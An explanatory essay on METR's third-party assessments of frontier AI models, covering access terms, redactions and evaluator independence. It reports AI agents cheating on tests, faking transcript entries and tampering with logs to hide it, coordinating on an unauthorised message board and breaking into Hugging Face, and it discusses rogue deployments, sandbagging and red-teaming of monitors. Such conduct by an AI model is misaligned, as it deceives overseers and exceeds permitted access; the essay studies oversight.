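# Chris Painter's case for independent third-party assessment of frontier AI models

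## Who Chris Painter is and why he wants outsiders to assess AI models

Chris Painter is president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He argues that people outside the AI companies should examine these models and tell the public what they find. Outside examination of an AI company's models or practices is usually called third-party assessment.

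Painter was previously a Technology and National Security Fellow at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and had worked on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology, according to METR's staff page *Chris Painter*. By February 2025 he was METR's policy director. As its president, he deals with governments and AI companies, and he has helped shape the companies' frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test for severe risks and reduce them. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The White House's Secret AI Rules + the State of Model Alignment* (2026) records his August 2026 interview on the podcast Hard Fork about bringing misbehaving AI agents under control. Much of what he recommends is work that METR does, so each step of his argument is worth examining separately.

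METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center. The team announced its separation in September 2023 and took its present name that December, as a standalone nonprofit, according to METR's list of updates. METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon". Researchers estimate how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, then run an AI model on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR researcher David Rein explained the measure in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), where the example was Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model may finish them much faster than a person would.

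Painter and his colleague Joel Becker discussed the resulting chart on the finance podcast Odd Lots in April 2026. A summary of the episode, *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours and says horizons now double about every four months, down from seven. Investors like the chart, but its makers caution that the tasks come from software engineering and machine learning, and that the horizon at 80% reliability is roughly a quarter of the horizon at 50%. A model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability could therefore handle only tasks of about three hours at 80%.

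Since then METR has moved beyond measuring ability. Its *Progress Report* (2026) organises the work around three questions: what AI agents inside the companies could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

### Outside assessment, audit and regulation

A company's own testing draws on the most knowledge, but the company decides what to publish. Companies often publish a risk report, which describes the dangers their models pose and explains why the company considers them acceptable. In the autumn of 2026, outside reviewers from METR assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claims in two sections of its August risk report.

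An audit compares an organisation with a standard set beforehand. METR, for example, holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks the design of an organisation's security controls against published criteria. There is no standard this settled for loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot reliably stop them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, a third-party assessor in this field is for now doing research, and part of the job is to work out what a good standard would contain.

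METR lacks a regulator's legal powers, so a company can refuse its requests for access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, complained that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent, Common Dreams reported. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and still bring in groups like METR. One Senate bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

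### The argument, step by step

Painter made his case to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, at a hearing that the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". His written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), opens with his view that legislators lack "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". He was asking the senators to start from the record of what had already happened, rather than from the forecasts that public argument about AI risk often relies on.

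The companies hold much of that record. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that Painter called for more public disclosure about what frontier models can do and about incidents involving them. At the same hearing, Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Some evidence supports his worry. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR explained in its progress report that it drew these cases from public documents, its own tests and private reports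 by the companies. It is unclear from this count how many more incidents the companies know of.

AI companies' voluntary disclosures will probably be patchy, and thinnest where the news is worst, even if the companies aren't deliberately hiding anything. They do publish some bad news, and several have disclosed that their models hacked outside systems. But a company that searches hard for dangerous behaviour pays for the search, and anything it finds may delay a product or help a plaintiff. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was preparing a bill to make developers liable for reckless design. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it may also give them a reason to write less down.

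Painter's own appearance is some evidence that outsiders can do better. Hawley had invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said that the invitation had come only the Friday before and that it had held dozens of meetings with Congress in recent weeks. So it was Painter who told the senators in public what METR had learned about the agents' conduct. The agents had worked out ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs, as Liu reported. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". The cheating widens the policy problem beyond network security, because legislators who know about it will also ask whether developers can trust their own test results.

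OpenAI let METR in, so this example cannot show what outsiders would learn from an unwilling company. And if agents tamper with logs, they may mislead both the company's staff and any assessor who depends on those logs. METR has drawn the same conclusion about logs, arguing in October 2026 that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

Outside assessors also need to be competent, since access is of little use to someone who cannot measure anything, and AI is difficult to measure. In its blurb for Painter's April interview, *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter* (2026), American Compass, in its own words rather than his, describes benchmarks and viral demonstrations as snapshots that reveal little about how AI behaves in complicated real settings. METR's own tests can also mislead, as some agents that appeared to complete its longer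 tasks had cheated.

Part of Painter's written testimony, according to METR, deals with how to anticipate future incidents. Senator Hawley's preferred remedy, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it", applies after the harm is done. That may be enough for a hacked company, which can recover its costs, but it does much less for harms too large for any developer to pay for, which might include loss of control. Evidence gathered early gives a government the chance to act before the harm occurs, but doesn't determine what it should do. The senators heard the same witnesses and still disagreed about whether stricter safeguards would give China an advantage. Taken this far, Painter's argument supports better public evidence about AI systems but leaves open how strictly to regulate them.

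### Why a test just before release comes too late

Outside assessment has often meant pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its public release. In a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that such testing is not an adequate framework for managing risk. It rejected the comparison with most products, such as cars, which can be inspected at the factory before they can hurt the public.

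METR's reason is that a model can be dangerous before its release. Companies use new models for their own research and engineering, a practice known as internal deployment, and a model can do damage there. Someone can also steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model run, even if the company never sells it.

Events in 2026 made the point about internal deployment less hypothetical. Companies use their most capable models internally first, often months before the public sees them, according to the advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. After studying such models at four companies, METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think they could hide a large one from an active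 investigation, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Agents then broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them in a cybersecurity evaluation.

Pre-deployment evaluations are still useful to people deciding whether to use a new model, and METR still runs them, including one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But a clean result in the week before launch is no evidence that the preceding months were safe. To judge those months, an assessor has to know which models the company runs internally, what permissions it gives them and how it monitors them, and has to return regularly, not just before each launch. METR calls periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for the risk that models pursue aims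 their developers did not intend. METR was judging its own project in a report to its donors, but the reasoning above supports periodic assessment without its endorsement.

An outsider's tests of a model's behaviour, however careful, will not show whether a thief could copy its weights. Finding that out requires examining the company's security practices, which takes different experts.

### Do insiders know better, and can outsiders keep secrets?

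It is largely true that a company's own staff understand its systems better than outsiders ever will, and any argument for giving outsiders deeper access has to address that objection. The staff chose the training data, wrote the monitoring software and can ask colleagues why something looks odd. When METR judged that monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work, it relied partly on what the companies told it about their models' design, and on their statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible.

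But people who know how a system works can still miss its faults, and those who built a defence are often poor at imagining how to get round it. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the monitoring systems that Anthropic uses on its internal agents, and a METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from another research group. Both exercises turned up vulnerabilities that METR described as novel. Outsiders who visit several companies can also compare them, which no company's staff can easily do. Cotra's concern about opaque judgement also applies. An insider may be right about a risk, but if the evidence stays inside the company, nobody else can check the reasoning or build a standard on it. The objection is a good reason for outsiders to work closely with staff, but it does little to justify leaving staff as the only judges.

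The harder objection is that every outside group with access to a company's secrets is one more place they could be stolen from. For example, on August 31, 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year (*Update on Security at METR*, 2026).

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had no access to sensitive data, but the application, which an AI had largely written, contained a key to METR's account for publicly available models. A flaw silently switched off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server, got an agent to reveal the key, and used it for three weeks. The stolen usage would have cost about $600,000, but the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally generate heavy traffic and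 strange error messages, and because the free credits had no spending limit.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money, and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, and tried to break into accounts and trick staff into giving up their credentials. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public website, and a bug made unpublished material reachable. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but by mistake it also held some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found and reported the vulnerability, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had briefly probed the same spot, apparently without noticing the bug. METR had taken the service offline during the first alarm, but restored it a few days later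 with the bug still there.

METR believes that the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. Calif, an outside security firm, validated METR's findings on the March theft and made its own assessment. Press coverage such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* follows METR's disclosure and adds no independent evidence. Before publishing its post, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made small wording changes at their request. It has since separated its public services from its internal systems, hired a head of security and set up alerts for unusual key use.

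These were near misses, as METR says, and they count in favour of the objection. The second is more worrying, because METR's rules for separating sensitive material had failed before any attacker arrived, and it was partly luck that nothing worse happened. How much a thief could have gained depends on what an assessor holds. METR's list of its sensitive data includes keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, records of models' hidden reasoning, and confidential facts about architecture, training and internal incidents. It does not include model weights. Someone who stole a key could misuse a model until the company cancelled the key, which is serious, but could not take a permanent copy of the model. But a company cannot cancel confidential facts once they are out. An assessor can keep fewer of them by working on the company's own computers and taking less away,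 but the company then controls the equipment.

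## What access METR has had at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have let METR examine their models on very different terms. The terms determine how much time METR gets, which version of a model it tests and whether it can read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. The terms also determine what non-public information METR receives, which staff it can question and who controls the published text.

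A short visit can establish that something happened, but it is poor evidence that nothing else did, and it leaves less time to catch mistakes. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face break-in, the investigators say they first took "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the agents' messages, for a phase of some project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. They would probably have missed the error if they had stopped after the two days first planned.

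The version matters because companies often fit public models with safeguards that block dangerous requests, and a tester may mistake a blocked request for a lack of ability. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had both the final model and a "railfree" version. The software around a model also matters. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show what an agent built on it could do.

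Without access to a model's chain of thought, a tester can see that the model failed a task but not whether it was trying, and may mistake cheating for an honest success. Even with that access, the tester needs to know whether the company trained the model to write reasoning that looks innocent. Only the company knows this, so assessors need non-public information. They also need it because a company's records of internal incidents may reveal dangers that no test has reproduced.

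Assessors also need to talk to the people who prepared the information. OpenAI's first batch of transcripts from the Hugging Face incident came from a search for signs of intrusion. Someone who didn't know this might have concluded that nearly every agent in the evaluation had joined the attack.

If the company controls publication, readers may be unable to tell what is missing from a report, even if the assessors know the truth. Most of METR's recent agreements allow the company to have material redacted from METR's published report. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could also redact non-public facts, but had no right to approve the report.

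The table gives the terms of these assessments and of the evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR (2026) published in September.

| Assessment | Time | Models and chain of thought | Other information and staff | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | One-month assessment window | Four companies' most capable internal models, with chain of thought | Non-public facts about capabilities, internal use and monitoring | Could redact non-public facts, but not block the report |
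| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | Final and "railfree" versions, with chain of thought | Answers to a questionnaire, reports of internal incidents | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts with chain of thought, but no use of the main model involved | Message-board records, talks with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public facts |
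| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 10 business days | The model, with visible reasoning | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview | Anthropic could edit the text, METR signed off on it |
| Research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | 11 weeks | No unrestricted access to unreleased models | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public facts |

### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5

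METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations going back to March 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals and evaluated GPT-4 and Claude. The next evaluation it lists as done in partnership with a company is of GPT-4o, in August 2024. METR reportedly had no special access for about a year after the first half of 2023, though many people in AI safety assumed at the time that it regularly saw models before their release. After GPT-4o, METR worked with OpenAI or Anthropic every few months, and it evaluated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025.

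In August 2025, METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. This modest score is reassuring only if the model was doing its best. METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. The review turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

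METR then asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" to help it judge whether the scores and the reasoning could be misleading. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. The answers helped because OpenAI's staff know things about the model that testing alone would not reveal. But they were still OpenAI's own claims, and METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement, with legal review of its report.

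By June 2026, METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run with the same agent software. The model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

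METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's misbehaviour and reported it. But if a later model seems to misbehave less, it might be safer or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine which is true, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Both organisations informally understood that the review was only to check for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's account doesn't show whether OpenAI would have used that right to block a damaging conclusion.

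Anthropic could also edit the text about Mythos 5.1, though METR wrote the first draft and signed off on the final version. METR had run only a few tests and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, and it called the assessment preliminary. Three weeks later, METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, also done in partnership with Anthropic.

### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The first review covered a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated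 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report before METR had published its review. METR (2026) therefore published two reviews in March, one of the version dated February 11 and one of the version it received on March 3, with an appendix on the differences. It promised another update if changes to the public version affected its opinion. In May, METR did much the same for a section on models automating research and development in Anthropic's February risk report, and it recommended that readers use the review of the original. If METR had published only the later review, the revisions could have hidden the faults it had found.

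Anthropic argued in its report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, citing a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

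METR's review of the August risk report addressed a finer difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

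METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. It also thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then. The public wording may have been accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the judgment was.

### The Frontier Risk Report

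For the Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. METR made this assessment itself, whereas a reviewer of a risk report starts from the argument the company chose to make. Each company provided its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and was not tied to any public release.

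METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before its planned publication, and their comments led to minor edits. They could not withhold approval, which METR called a "meaningful improvement" on earlier arrangements.

METR also conceded that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR told readers only about redactions that it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave silently for any reason. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, and readers cannot know whether one did.

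### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". This is embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks.

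EconoTimes reported that six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls within them, so its power to redact depends on how narrow the categories are and how strictly it reads them.

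METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 on a study of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

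The estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations were that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

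*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but much less sure how much AI itself had contributed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also could not establish how well the result applies to messier work, because much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits that qualification and describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

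Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because of the redactions, so they have to rely on METR's judgement, though no longer on Anthropic's alone. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have settled on a different figure.

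### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was still under way when it let outsiders in. For the cybersecurity test that led to the break-in, which used a benchmark called ExploitGym, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts thousands of agents on the board, but the investigators counted roughly 1,200.)

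Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that these agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours but believed the automated scorer would reject it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, investigated the incident with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. On their first visit, at the end of July, they worked with a selected set of transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions. They noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check how complete the data was, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote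 it. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

OpenAI did not have to share this much, and METR praised it for doing so. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what the model had written, but could not test their explanations by changing its instructions or task and watching what it did.

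The three investigators also could not read everything in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the investigators handed much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no case of them lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Some of the records were also unreliable because the agents in the incident had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small experiments among the faked entries, but could not rule out having missed larger ones.

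OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. That excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. Within the period, the investigators had seven agreed questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they collaborated or concealed what they did. OpenAI added a question about whether the benchmark had contributed.

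The day before the agreement, METR had published its own account of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The agreed scope included none of these questions. METR had accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigators provided those facts in great detail, but they could say little about how OpenAI's models developed this tendency, and they did not assess whether its safeguards had been adequate.

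OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the chain of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. OpenAI also wrote its own report, which drew partly on the investigation. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so METR's findings are not an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

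## Whether METR is independent of the companies it assesses

An assessor with excellent access may still describe a company too favorably. People who argue about METR's independence often mean different safeguards against this. An assessor is financially independent if its income does not depend on the company. It is personally independent if the people doing the work have no relatives or close friends there, and professionally independent if none of them recently worked for the company or hopes to. It also needs to be able to report bad news without fear of losing access next time.

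Suppose a nonprofit takes no money from AI companies and sends a researcher to check one company's safety measures. The researcher left that company eight months ago, used to share a flat with the head of its safety team, and knows that next year's projects depend on the company inviting the nonprofit back. The nonprofit meets the financial test of independence but none of the others. If the evidence is ambiguous, even an honest researcher may interpret it in the company's favor without noticing.

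### Donations and free tokens

METR is mostly financially independent of the companies it assesses. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. These are METR's rules, and Painter, as its president, has an interest in defending them.

Other evaluators' rules differ from METR's. The nonprofit Transluce accepts donations from company employees and publishes the proportions. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from people at Anthropic and 6% from people at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Apollo Research generally asks companies to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation, according to Apollo Research's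 *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Financial auditors also charge the companies they audit, so METR's rule on fees is stricter than theirs.

METR has enough money to be strict with the companies it assesses. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Less than a year earlier, it had said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, provided METR's first large-scale funding. Its other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income.

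The exception is free use of the companies' models, which the companies meter in tokens. METR uses the tokens for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) points out that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell and thinks METR could resell its supply for many millions of dollars, though Gyges adds that METR would never do so. How METR uses the tokens matters more than their resale value. Tokens for an evaluation are part of the access, since nobody can test an unreleased model unless the company supplies it, but tokens for everyday engineering are closer to a grant. METR calls the supply "significant" without giving its dollar value, but its normal use was heavy enough to help hide the $600,000 theft in March.

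SE Gyges also examines where the donors' money comes from. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work, and its main funders are investors in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. According to SE Gyges, METR has mostly cut that tie but recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. SE Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's published list of donors, which METR acknowledges is incomplete, names neither organisation. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Several prominent METR employees used to hold senior posts at Coefficient.

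*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the pattern extends beyond METR. It maps the connections of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks readers how they would feel about the same arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

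Most people would reasonably feel uneasy that some of the people whose money reaches METR indirectly could lose from a finding that hurt Anthropic. But neither critic shows that a donor asked for a more favorable report, and some donors may lean the other way, since people who pay for research on AI catastrophes presumably expect to read about danger. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out individuals at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. The company ties would tend to make an assessor too lenient, while the movement's influence would tend to make it too alarmed. These errors need not cancel out, because an assessor could overstate the danger from AI in general and still be generous about one company's precautions.

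### Spouses, friends and employers

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed accountants' rules, under which having lived with or dated someone at the audited firm would generally count as a conflict.

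The specific American rules are narrower than that. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept an accounting firm as independent if the spouse, parent, child or sibling of someone on the audit team is a director of the audited company or helps to prepare its accounts. Friends and former partners fall instead under a general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. METR's conflict-of-interest policy contains a similar test, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR says it mitigates conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its reports.

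Curi reported a marriage that is a more serious concern by the accountants' standard. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation concluded. That answers the charge that the investigator was assessing OpenAI while a spouse sat on its foundation's board, but not the questions of when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the post and what should happen now. An accounting firm would have to keep the investigator off any new audit of OpenAI.

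People also move from AI companies to METR. An Anthropic employee had recently left for METR when Curi wrote. The economist Tom Cunningham came to METR from OpenAI in 2025 and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The American auditing rules would probably allow this, because they bar a former employee only from audits of the period when that person worked for the client. Scientific journals would expect Cunningham to disclose the OpenAI job. *PNAS*, for example, treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

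A job someone hopes to get is more worrying than one they have left, because the company can still decide whether to offer it. One of the evaluators in METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its own report, which Bak-Coleman cites. Readers still have to guess how much the talks mattered, and they cannot check the evaluator's judgement themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. The American accountants' professional code requires more than disclosure. An auditor who is discussing a job with a client must tell the firm and leave the audit until the talks are over.

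### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard and checklist for third-party evaluations, on December 4, 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR staff contributed to the standard, so the evaluators helped write the test of independence they now apply to themselves.

AEF-1 requires that the "system provider", the company whose model is under evaluation, did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2). The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (2.3). It must also disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (2.4), with specific questions about a competitor's shares in the evaluator and about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

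Bak-Coleman is right to object to the word "simultaneously", because an evaluator who left the company last month or has an offer from it can truthfully answer no. METR recorded a "No" in the Anthropic study despite the job talks. The Frontier Risk Report's checklist also omits Cunningham's time at OpenAI, though METR had announced in an earlier progress report that he came from there. The general wording of section 2.4 of AEF-1 seems broad enough to require disclosure of a pending job offer, but the checklist has no question about one. That is a weakness, because a checklist is most useful for the things people forget or would rather not mention. It would be easy to fix by adding one question about employment in the past few years and another about current job talks.

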